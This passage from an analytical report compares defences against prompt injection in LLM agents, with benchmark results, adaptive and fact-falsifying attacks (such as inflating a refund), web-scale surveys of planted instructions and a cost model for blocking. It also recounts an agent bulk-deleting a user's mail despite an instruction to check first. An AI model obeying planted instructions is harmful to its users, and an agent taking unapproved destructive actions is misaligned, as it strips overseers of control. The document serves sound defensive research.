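Five of the seven defences reduced attack success to below 2%, but all five also stopped the agent from completing a large share of its tasks. DRIFT reduced task completion the least of the five, but the agent still failed 14 of the 32 tasks it had completed without a defence.

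ProtectAI's zero is surprising because a ProtectAI detector flagged only 0.6% of harmless texts in Chen, Yin and colleagues' comparison. At that rate, an agent that reads seven tool results per task would get a false alarm in about 4% of tasks. But their harmless texts came from language exercises such as correcting grammar, whereas every AgentDyn task contains an instruction that the agent needs. The two studies may also have used different versions or settings.

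PromptGuard 2 shows why clean utility alone isn't enough to judge a defense. With no attack present, the defended agent completes 60.0% of its tasks, four tasks more than the undefended agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Under attack, it completes only 20.8%, because the software discards the whole tool result when the detector finds something suspicious, and that result often includes the facts the agent was looking for. An attacker could therefore stop the user's work without stealing anything.

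Meta-SecAlign has the best balance of security and functionality in the table, but comparing it with GPT-4o is misleading. The Llama model it comes from completed only 10.0% of the clean tasks, which contain no attack, and had an attack success rate of 11.9%. Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of the clean tasks, a gain that must come mostly from better use of tools or a better fit with the test software. Only the fall in attack success rate, from 11.9% to 9.0%, concerns security. That fall understates the benefit, since the Llama model failed at most of its work and probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks too.

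In AgentDyn, the agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. In a product, some of the actions that DRIFT or Progent refused could have become questions for the user instead. Those interruptions would be a smaller loss than the unfinished work.

### Why CaMeL completed nothing

CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with every model tested. It fixes its program before it reads any outside content, so Maria's tile order would fail unless the model had predicted that the shop would ask for a code and included a step to fetch it from her email.

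The zero attack success rate in this test is therefore weak evidence of security. Attacks have little chance of succeeding against an agent that completes no tasks, just as they would against the invented assistant that refuses every request.

CaMeL's results also depend on how well it is configured. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, left it out of their AgentDyn runs because it requires extensive policies for each setting. A missing or overly strict policy can block a call that a carefully configured CaMeL would allow, so the score of zero may reflect both the fixed plan and the configuration. Better policies alone would probably not have raised the score much, because a policy can't add a call that the program never makes.

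### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDyn's main results rely on a single fixed attack from AgentDojo. Developers of defences have had access to it since 2024, so a detector may score well just because it recognises the attack's wording.

AutoDojo replaces the fixed attack with adaptive ones. Its simulated attacker has no access to the model, doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences this way on the banking, Slack and travel settings of AgentDojo, which together have 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, also a 2024 model. DataFilter is a language model that deletes planted instructions from tool results.

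| Defence | Clean utility | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but it also prevented the agent from doing 13 of the 38 tasks it could otherwise do. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 109 of 389 cases (28.0%), and allowing the attacker twice as many rounds raised this only to 30.8%. PIGuard still roughly halved the attack success rate, but a defender who had tested it only with the fixed attack would have expected complete protection for the same loss of functionality.

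ROPE, CaMeL and Progent, which enforce their rules with ordinary code, held up better than DRIFT, which relies on a language model to judge doubtful actions. Successful attacks on DRIFT rose from about 10 cases to about 25. The true attack success rates for DRIFT and Progent may be higher, because the attacks were adapted to a configuration that was cheaper to run than the one in the final test.

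In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. An attacker could always go back to the fixed attack, but Ma and colleagues deliberately excluded that option to measure what newly written attacks add. For a row such as Progent's or ROPE's, a cautious reader should therefore treat the higher of the two success rates as the minimum an attacker could achieve. The researchers also ran each test only once and don't treat small differences as findings.

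AutoDojo's attacker is fairly weak. Ma and colleagues report that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and others, attackers with full knowledge of the defence and ample resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences based on prompts or filters. However, Nasr's study tested none of the designs that limit an agent's actions.

### How much the user leaves open

The same defence can be much safer for some requests than for others. Ma and colleagues grouped the user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. The table shows how often attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in each group.

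| What the user leaves open | Example | No defence, fixed attack | PIGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one I give here | 43.3% | 17.3% |
| Details such as the amount or the recipient | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 31.1% |
| The action itself | Do everything on my to-do list at this web address | 87.5% | 54.2% |

The top figure, 87.5%, comes from only 24 attack cases across four user tasks. AgentDyn has a larger sample, with 114 cases in which the user leaves the action open, and its results follow the same order. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 23.6%, 58.0% and 73.7% of cases. The pattern appeared in AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub settings but not in its daily life setting, where the agent read much the same outside content whatever the user had asked for.

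The order makes sense because a filter can't judge the earlier tile invoice from its text alone. If Maria names the supplier, the amount and the account herself, nothing in the invoice should change what the assistant does.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Progent and DRIFT achieved part of this safety by limiting many of the most open tasks to read-only tools, which also blocks changes that the user wanted.

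A single published attack success rate thus depends on the mix of requests in the test. Only 6% of the attack cases in these AgentDojo settings involve a request that leaves the action open. If half of a firm's requests were of that kind and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, PIGuard's attack success rate would rise from 28.0% to about 39%.

### Newer models and old attacks

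GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are far behind the models that companies deploy in late 2026. Newer models resist the standard attacks well without any added defence. In AgentDyn, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks that Li and colleagues wrote for AgentDyn's settings raised these rates only to 3.0% and 5.6%.

The loss of functionality from some defences has not fallen in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's clean tasks without a defence, 13.3% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI or Tool Filter. A more capable agent still can't complete a task if the defence has deleted information or removed a tool that the task requires.

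For a newer model, the trade-off between security and functionality can look very poor. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard lowered GPT-5.4-mini's clean utility from 77.2% to 47.4% and the success rate of adaptive attacks from 8.7% to 5.1%. The agent completed 17 fewer of the 57 tasks, while the defence prevented 14 of 389 attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's clean utility fell by more, from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard in place.

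A low attack success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak, so defenders can't conclude from it that a new model needs no protection. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained the newest models on the well-known attack templates. They also acknowledge that the attacks in their test are relatively weak against such models, and that research on attacks lags behind research on defences.

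### Attacks on the task that the user requested

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon, supports the more cautious reading. In most tests, planted text tries to give the agent a new job, such as forwarding invoices. The Amazon researchers tested attacks that leave the agent on its original job and try to change the result. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains false statements meant to raise it to $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to pay a refund either way, so the attack changes only the amount.

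The researchers built 90 such cases for an office assistant, a software project and an online marketplace, with 1,433 attacks in all. Each user request states which source decides the matter, so an agent always has a way to find the right answer. They tested five models on these cases: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 11.1% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had resisted all but 0.9% of the fixed attacks in AgentDyn. The other four models ranged from 12.9% to 23.2%. These averages cover all five:

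| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 98.5% | 10.4% |
| DRIFT's masking only | 98.0% | 6.6% |
| All of DRIFT | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% |

Progent reduced the agent's completed work by a fifth and added almost no security. It blocked only 5 of the 64 harmful calls that GLM-5 attempted and 3 of the 52 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted. Progent did well in AgentDojo because the attacker there usually needs a tool or a recipient that the user's task doesn't call for. In this test, the harmful action is an ordinary refund with the wrong amount, and the permissions often can't specify the right amount in advance because the agent has to look it up.

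DRIFT's plan and checklist have the same weakness. They lowered clean utility by about 9 points and added no protection beyond the masking. On AgentDojo, by contrast, DRIFT reports that adding the plan and checker to the masking reduced attack success from 9.0% to 1.4%. Both results are right, because a plan helps when the attacker wants a different action but does little when the attacker wants the same action with a different value.

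Planted text that told the agent what result to aim for succeeded in 15.0% of cases with no defence and 2.4% with the masking. The masking was much less effective against false statements of fact, such as a wrong figure for the authorised refund, which succeeded in 18.6% of cases without it and 12.1% with it. Tests that contain only planted instructions would not reveal this difference.

These rates don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. The study pairs each attack with a task that leads the agent to the decision the attacker wants to influence, and a real attacker can't arrange that. But real users rarely state which record should settle a dispute, so a deployed agent may have less guidance than the agents in this study.

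### Who ran the tests

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from one circle of researchers. Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis and Chaowei Xiao of Johns Hopkins University co-wrote the papers on three of the defences (ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard) and both of the newer tests (AgentDyn and AutoDojo). Hao Li led the work on AgentDyn, DRIFT and PIGuard, and Xinhang Ma led the work on ROPE and AutoDojo.

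This doesn't make the results wrong, and some of them go against the researchers' own interests. They reported that GPT-4o completed a tenth of AgentDyn's tasks with PIGuard in place, and that adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases. The good results for ROPE deserve more caution because it is the newest of the three defences and its designers had inside knowledge of AgentDyn. A GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's clean tasks in the original ROPE study and 43.3% in the AutoDojo study. The second result shows that the first was repeatable, but it isn't an independent check because the two research teams overlapped.

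Several other papers contain AgentDyn figures, but some of them copy the figures instead of repeating the tests. *AgentWatcher* (2026) takes its results for competing defences from the AgentDyn paper and adds a new result only for its own method, which completed 48.3% of the tasks with no successful attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes new runs with Llama 3.1 8B, but its row for Meta-SecAlign comes from recordings that AgentDyn's researchers released. The same number in three papers may therefore come from one experiment. *RAISED* (2026) applies AgentDyn to Gemma and Nemotron models, which extends the evidence to more models but does not confirm the results for GPT-4o.

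The Amazon study is more useful as an outside check because it shares no authors with those five papers and ran its own tests of DRIFT, Progent and CaMeL. It used different tasks and models, so its numbers can't match AgentDyn's exactly, but readers can compare the pattern of losses. In this table, the AgentDojo and AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o-mini, and the Amazon figures are averages over five newer models.

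| Defence | Clean utility, AgentDojo (three settings) | Clean utility, AgentDyn | Clean utility, Amazon's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

CaMeL greatly reduces functionality in all three tests. Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for their settings and still measured a clean utility of only 13.3%, so poor configuration is unlikely to be the main reason for CaMeL's scores of zero in AgentDyn. The results for DRIFT and Progent are less consistent. Progent preserves more functionality than DRIFT in AgentDojo but less in the other two tests, so any general ranking of the two on this measure would be unreliable.

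Studies can report different results for the same defence, even when they use the same model and benchmark. DRIFT's developers measured a loss of about 6 points of clean utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, while the AutoDojo study measured a loss of about 18. The AutoDojo study left out the office workspace because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. This exclusion may explain part of the gap.

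AgentDojo and AgentDyn are best understood as two extremes. Few of the tasks in AgentDojo require planning along the way, and all of those in AgentDyn do. If d is the share of a firm's tasks that an agent can't plan in advance, a rough estimate of the loss is

expected loss = (1 − d) × loss in AgentDojo + d × loss in AgentDyn

For Progent with GPT-4o-mini, the losses are 3.5 and 40 percentage points. The estimated loss is about 7 points if a tenth of the tasks are unpredictable and about 22 if half are. The formula ignores other differences between the tests, such as the length of the tasks and the number of tools. Still, "preserves utility" and "loses nearly everything" can both accurately describe the same software, depending on the tasks.

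### Planted instructions on public web pages

None of these tests measures how often attacks happen. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the researchers put an attack in every security case. A firm needs to know how many hostile messages or pages its own systems will encounter before it can weigh lost work against prevented harm.

The public web is the easiest place to look for prompt injections. In a 2026 study, Google's threat intelligence teams searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. They had Gemini classify the purpose of the suspicious text, then reviewed the results by hand. Much of what they found was text that site owners had planted to change an assistant's tone as a prank, add useful context to AI summaries, keep AI systems away or promote their own businesses, none of which is an attack in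 any serious sense.

A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete its user's files. Google judged these attempts unsophisticated and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

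The 32% increase is hard to use because Google did not publish the totals. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would call for a very different response than a rise from 25,000 to 33,000, though both are 32%. Two snapshots three months apart also can't establish a lasting trend. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from real websites in the same week. Those examples confirm that such pages exist but don't show how common they are.

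In the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Website operators had placed about 81% of the instructions themselves. When the researchers added instructions found through two other search services, the most common purposes in the combined set included protecting a site's content from AI systems and identifying automated visitors.

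The same study measured how often 13 models obeyed instructions planted in a page they were summarising, over 5,200 trials. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. However, an attacker has little to gain from corrupting a summary, and a single failure would do more harm if the model had access to an email account or a command line.

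The search also provides a realistic measure of false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues' initial list of 3,963 suspicious phrases matched 27,860 passages in the archive, but more than half of these were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem. A simple phrase filter on a browsing agent would therefore block many pages that only discuss attacks, which would affect security teams more than most users.

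These studies establish that planted instructions are already on the public web, that they are rare on an average page, and that most of the visible ones are crude. They can't show how many of the pages that agents visit are hostile, because agents don't choose pages at random and attackers will prefer pages that many agents read. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss a careful attack with new wording, including the false statements of fact that worked in the Amazon study. Google's search also left out most social media.

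Both studies also left out private email, shared documents and company chat, where an attacker can choose a victim and tailor the text to that person's work. Even if Maria's assistant never opens a hostile web page, it may still receive a fake invoice for tiles from someone who knows her firm is building a roof.

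## How should a defender choose how much to restrict?

Maria can't look up how many hostile emails her assistant will receive, but she still has to decide what it should do with a suspicious one. The right choice depends on how likely the email is to be malicious, how much a successful attack would harm her, and what she would lose if the assistant blocked a legitimate one.

### The cost threshold

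Hermon and colleagues derive a rule for the simplest case, in which the software must either let a suspicious passage through or remove it. Let p be the probability that the passage is malicious, A the cost of a successful attack, and B the cost of wrongly blocking harmless text. On average:

- letting the passage through costs p × A
- blocking it costs (1 − p) × B

Blocking is the cheaper choice when the first amount is larger than the second, which gives

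block when p > B / (A + B)

or, in terms of the two costs,

block when A / B > (1 − p) / p

In the earlier example, only 3% of the detector's alarms were real. For such an alarm, the right-hand side is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. Maria should block the email only if a successful attack would cost her more than about 32 times as much as losing an honest message. If an honest message is worth £20 to her on average, the attack would have to cost her more than about £650.

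The threshold differs greatly between uses. Suppose a translation service loses £500 when it drops a genuine line from a safety notice, and £20 when a planted sentence spoils a translation and someone has to redo it. It should remove a sentence only if the probability of malice is above 500 / 520, or 96%. For an agent that pays invoices, suppose holding an honest payment costs £4 of an employee's time and paying an impostor costs £1,840. The agent should hold any payment with more than a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. If a sentence has a 3% chance of being malicious, the translation service should keep it, but the invoice agent should hold the payment.

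Hermon and colleagues also prove that no fixed policy can be best for everyone. For any probability between 0 and 1, blocking can be right or wrong depending on how much harm mistakes would do the owner, so a defence that always treats the same passage the same way must be wrong for some owners. A better model can reduce the number of doubtful passages, but it can't determine from the text how much a mistake would harm the owner. The researchers conclude that developers should make the strictness of a defence adjustable.

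The rule assumes that every malicious passage succeeds once the software lets it through. If only a share s of them succeed, Maria should block when

A / B > (1 − p) / (p × s)

If the attack success rate s is 10%, the ratio for a 3% alarm rises from 32 to about 320, so an owner whose model resists attacks well can reasonably block less. But most published success rates come from attacks that don't adapt to the defence, so an owner who uses them for s will probably underestimate the value of blocking.

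### When nobody knows how common attacks are

The 3% figure came from an invented mailbox in which one email in 2,000 was malicious. Searches of the public web show that planted instructions are rare on an average page, but they don't cover private mail, so the true rate for Maria's firm could easily be ten times higher or lower. With the same detector, the share of alarms that are real would be

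- 0.3% if one email in 20,000 is malicious
- 3% if one in 2,000 is
- 24% if one in 200 is

The corresponding cost ratios are about 316, 32 and 3. The table applies them to four decisions about a flagged email, again with invented costs, and assumes that every attack the software lets through succeeds.

| Possible restriction | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a successful attack | Ratio | 0.3% of alarms real | 3% real | 24% real |
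|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a sentence from a translation | £500 | £20 | 0.04 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Leave the email out of Maria's daily summary | £5 | £50 | 10 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Stop a reply to a new address | £5 | £500 | 100 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Hold a payment to a new account | £4 | £1,840 | 460 | Block | Block | Block |

The first and last decisions stay the same across a hundredfold range of attack rates, so Maria can settle them today without better attack statistics. The middle two depend on how common attacks are, so she should collect evidence for those and expect to change her mind about them.

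### Attackers respond to the choice

The calculation treats p as independent of the defences, but attackers choose their targets partly by what the defences allow. Suppose sending Maria's assistant a fake invoice costs an attacker £1 and success brings £1,840. The attack is profitable if it succeeds more than once in 1,840 tries. A filter that lowers the success rate from 40% to 5% reduces the attacker's average return from £736 to £92 per email. This protects Maria much better, but the attacker still has reason to continue because the emails remain profitable.

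Spot checks have the same weakness when attempts are this cheap. If Maria carefully checks a random half of all payments, the other half still make the attack profitable. But a rule that the assistant may never pay an account it has seen only in an email removes the return on this kind of attack altogether. The attacker then has to find another method or another victim.

A defender should therefore use the probability of attack they expect after making the choice. If Maria checks every new account by telephone and sees no fake invoices for a year, that doesn't show she could safely stop checking, because the checks may be the reason nobody tries.

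### Losses that can't be undone

Averages also count ten losses of £1,000 the same as one loss of £10,000, which is reasonable for a firm that can absorb either. But if Maria's firm has £30,000 in the bank, a loss of £60,000 would close it, so a 1% chance of that loss is far worse than its average cost of £600 suggests.

One remedy is to reduce the largest possible loss. If the bank refuses transfers above £2,000 a day from the account the assistant uses, no planted email can empty the firm's reserves through that account, whatever the model does. Another remedy is to make actions reversible, for example by holding a message that Maria can release an hour later, because she can't recall it once it has reached a stranger.

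Agents can cause permanent losses without any attacker. In early 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let the agent OpenClaw work on her email, and it started deleting messages in bulk. Fortune (2026) reports that she had first tried it on a small "toy" email list. An instruction to check with her had protected her in the trial, but it failed on her real inbox because the inbox was too large. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

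The instruction to check with Yue was only more text for the model to read. Ordinary software could have enforced the same limit, for example by moving deleted mail to a folder that the agent can't empty. That would have used some of her storage space, but it would also protect her mail if a planted email caused the deletion.

### Options between allowing and blocking

Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can do more than allow or block. The software can ask the user, run an action in a sandbox, continue with fewer permissions, or keep a passage as text while preventing it from triggering anything. These options often work better than either allowing or blocking, but each has drawbacks, such as delay, interruptions and some remaining risk.

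The same arithmetic can compare them. Take the reply to a new address, with an attack cost of £500, a wrong-block cost of £5 and a 3% chance of malice. Suppose that asking Maria takes 30 seconds, worth 25p, that she never refuses an honest message, and that she catches a share d of the malicious ones. The average costs are then

- allow: 0.03 × £500 = £15
- block: 0.97 × £5 = £4.85
- ask: £0.25 + 0.03 × (1 − d) × £500

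If Maria catches 90% of attacks, asking her costs £1.75 and is clearly the best option. If she catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking costs about £13.20, nearly as much as having no protection. Asking costs less than blocking only if she catches more than about 69% of attacks.

An approval prompt is therefore more useful the better people respond to it, but few products measure how well they do. What the software does while it waits also matters. If it saves the reply as a draft, Maria loses an hour when she is busy, but if it discards the reply after a minute without an answer, the prompt effectively blocks the reply.

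### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

A defender who distrusts all these probabilities may prefer the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of letting an email through is A, and the worst outcome of blocking it is B, so the defender blocks whenever A is larger than B. In the formula above, this is the same as assuming every email has a 50% chance of being malicious. In a mailbox where one email in 2,000 is malicious, that assumption is 1,000 times too high.

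A defender who always used this method would soon have to block everything, because any email might contain planted text that leads to the worst result the assistant's tools allow. Maria would have to block her customers' enquiries too, since a theft would cost her more than any single enquiry is worth.

Blocking can also have terrible consequences. For example, a filter might withhold an engineer's warning that a scaffold is unsafe. Comparing the worst result of an attack with only the ordinary result of a block is therefore unfair.

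Worst-case reasoning is sensible for a few actions where the loss would be ruinous or permanent, the estimated probability could be wrong by enough to reverse the decision, and the restriction would disrupt little work. Payments to new accounts meet all three conditions, and the disruption is small because a telephone call takes a few minutes and new accounts are uncommon. Reading incoming mail fails the third condition, because blocking it would remove most of the assistant's value.

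### Waiting or banning

Some organisations have concluded that the safest choice for now is not to use agents at all. In late 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, contain an agent that can act on websites where the user is logged in. Gartner judged them "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", as quoted in APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*.

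Besides planted text, Gartner's reasons include mistaken purchases caused by an agent's faulty reasoning, passwords lost to fake websites, and employees who tell the browser to complete their security training for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. The advice is less absolute than the report's title. According to Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, an organisation can first assess the AI service behind a browser and, if it finds the risk acceptable, approve the browser and teach staff to keep highly sensitive material out of view while using it.

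Employers reacted similarly to OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who told his startup's 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts because nobody had vetted it. A Meta executive told his team they could lose their jobs for running it on their regular work laptops. The South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated.

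This position is strongest when a tool is new. A startup with 20 people can't test an agent properly in the week it becomes popular, and a month's delay does little harm if the tool isn't yet part of anyone's job. The firm can still adopt the agent later, but it can't retrieve leaked data.

The main objection to a ban is that employees will use the tools anyway. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. This is a commentator's opinion, but it fits Beautement and colleagues' finding that staff work around burdensome rules. People who use an agent secretly are also unlikely to report it when something goes wrong.

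Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many employees would keep using an assistant after a ban and how much riskier unapproved use is, both of which an employer could try to estimate. Suppose 100 employees would use an approved assistant with sensible limits, and each adds one unit of risk. After a ban, 20 of them switch to an unapproved assistant. If unapproved use is four times as risky, the total falls from 100 units to 80. If it is six times as risky, the total rises to 120, and the firm also loses the work the other 80 would have done with the assistant.

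A ban is easier to defend if it covers only what the employer controls, as Grad's did, and if the employer says what would end it. China's government has both restricted and promoted OpenClaw. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese agencies and state-owned companies were warning staff not to install it on office devices, while some local governments were offering million-dollar subsidies to companies that innovate with it. One source said regulators had extended the restriction to some personal devices, and another said their agency had only issued a warning. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines for people who use the agent.

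### Deploying agents but limiting the damage

Government cyber agencies mostly recommend using agents within tight limits. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

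Their examples concern permissions that seemed convenient at setup. One is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only on the first day. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

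The agencies also warn about old permissions that remain in force. If the software sets an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit them after circumstances have changed. Checking each call prevents this, but it adds some delay and requires someone to maintain the rules.

With this approach, the defender accepts that attacks will sometimes succeed, as David C does in his advice on prompt injection. The Record, a security news site, quotes him as saying organisations have to manage the remaining risk through "careful design, build, and operation".

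The guidance is hard to apply because most useful office work is sensitive. Maria's mailbox contains customers' addresses, prices and bank details, so she can't use an email assistant if agents are allowed only for non-sensitive tasks. TechInformed summarises the guidance more permissively, as advice to begin with low-risk tasks before giving agents more autonomy. On that reading, Maria could start with searches and drafts, and add automatic replies once she had evidence that they were safe.

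The agencies wrote mainly for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. For a power company, a successful attack might cost thousands of times more than a refused task, so even the strict reading could pass the cost threshold. A building firm that applied it without considering its own costs would probably give up too much functionality.

### Herley's argument about users' time

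Limits on agents often depend on people to approve actions, read warnings and check files. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that security experts give no weight to this kind of effort. He argued that people are often rational to ignore advice about passwords, fake websites and browser warnings, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

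He proposed a test. If a share p of users fall victim to an attack each year, each victim suffers harm H, and the advice lowers the share by Δp, then the advice is worthwhile only when

yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours repairing the damage. The average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that prevented every case would still waste more time than it saved if users spent more than about one second a day following it.

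Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. If each victim spent ten hours repairing the damage, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Examining web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley also knew of no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm.

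He argued that experts make the opposite mistake when they describe the worst that could happen to a victim. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year, a victim loses 270 times as much as the average user. Advice that seems obviously worthwhile when compared with a victim's loss can be a waste of time when compared with the average user's loss.

The test applies readily to Maria's approval prompts. Answering 80 prompts a day at five seconds each takes her about 27 hours over 240 working days. Even if she caught every attack, the prompts would be worth that time only if they prevented more than 27 hours' worth of loss a year. If she caught only 13.6% of attacks, the total threatened loss would have to be almost 200 hours' worth a year.

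Herley's numbers don't apply directly to LLM-integrated systems. In many of his cases, banks refunded the stolen money, so users mainly lost time, but a firm that pays an impostor's invoice may lose the whole amount. His method also averages over all users, which hides rare losses large enough to close a business. It leaves out harm to others, such as the customers an infected assistant would message. There might also have been more victims if everyone had ignored the security advice.

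He still saw value in security advice, but recommended that experts estimate how often attacks succeed, put the most valuable advice first, withdraw advice that no longer helps, and direct training at the people most at risk. For an agent's owner, this favours protections that require no daily effort, such as removing an unused permission, and saves Maria's attention for the few decisions where she can make a difference.

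### Deploying broadly and improving the models

Companies that build agents tend to put more emphasis on what customers would lose by waiting. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's developer conference that "every single company" needs an "OpenClaw strategy". Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Nvidia simultaneously introduced NemoClaw, a set of services the company says can make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start tasks on their own computer from a phone.

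These companies don't claim that better models are enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine trained models with automatic checks and sandboxes, and Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that Nvidia and several startups were working on safer versions of OpenClaw for businesses. Their position is distinct in its defaults, which make agents available to everyone, turn on protections that interrupt people as little as possible, and leave the strictest settings for those who ask for them.

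There is a good case for light restrictions. Strict ones prevent useful work every day, while most users may never meet a serious attack. Newer models also resist the standard attacks far better than 2024 models did. If this continues, a firm that builds its work around strict permissions may be giving up useful work for protection that it will soon need less. Widespread use also reveals problems that a laboratory test would miss.

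The main objection is that a low failure rate still produces many victims when millions of people use a product. In a test Anthropic commissioned, one in 1,100 attempts succeeded. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 900 successes. Real attackers can also adapt their texts, which the attackers in the test could not do. Developers earn money from every new customer, but the customer usually bears the loss when an agent sends the wrong file. A developer may therefore accept a different level of risk than Maria would, even when both have the same facts.

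Claims that a product is safer also need measurements. Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing company Authority Hacker, wrote that Dispatch could do 90% of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way", but both percentages are his impression as a user, not test results.

Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about whose losses to count. Gartner is thinking of large companies whose employees are logged in to many systems at once, the cyber agencies of power grids and defence, and the developers also of people who want help with a shopping list. Their advice conflicts most for someone like Maria, whose assistant is too useful to switch off and can do enough harm to need limits.

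### A choice for Maria's email assistant

Maria can combine the second and third positions by using a capable, well-trained model and limiting what it can do for each request. When she asks for a reply to Tom, the software writes a short, Progent-style list of permissions for that task and cancels them once the reply is sent. The assistant still has all three properties that Meta warns about in its Rule of Two, but it can write only to Tom.

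Her settings for other actions depend mainly on whether she could undo a mistake:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Allowed where the request needs it | Most tasks are impossible without it |
| Translate a document | Keep the full text, and remove the tools for sending and paying | Saves the safety instructions, and a planted order has no tool to use |
| Change the calendar | Allowed, with a daily list of changes and an undo button | A false entry costs a few minutes |
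| Reply to someone Maria named | Automatic, without attachments | A stranger can't receive the message |
| Write to a new address or attach a file | Save a draft for Maria to send | She can't recall a leaked document |
| Delete mail | Move it to a folder that only Maria can empty | She can restore it |
| Pay an invoice | Prepare the payment for Maria to approve at the bank; for a new account, she first calls a number already on file | The money may be gone for good |
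| Install a skill or change its own standing instructions | Off | One mistake could affect every later task |

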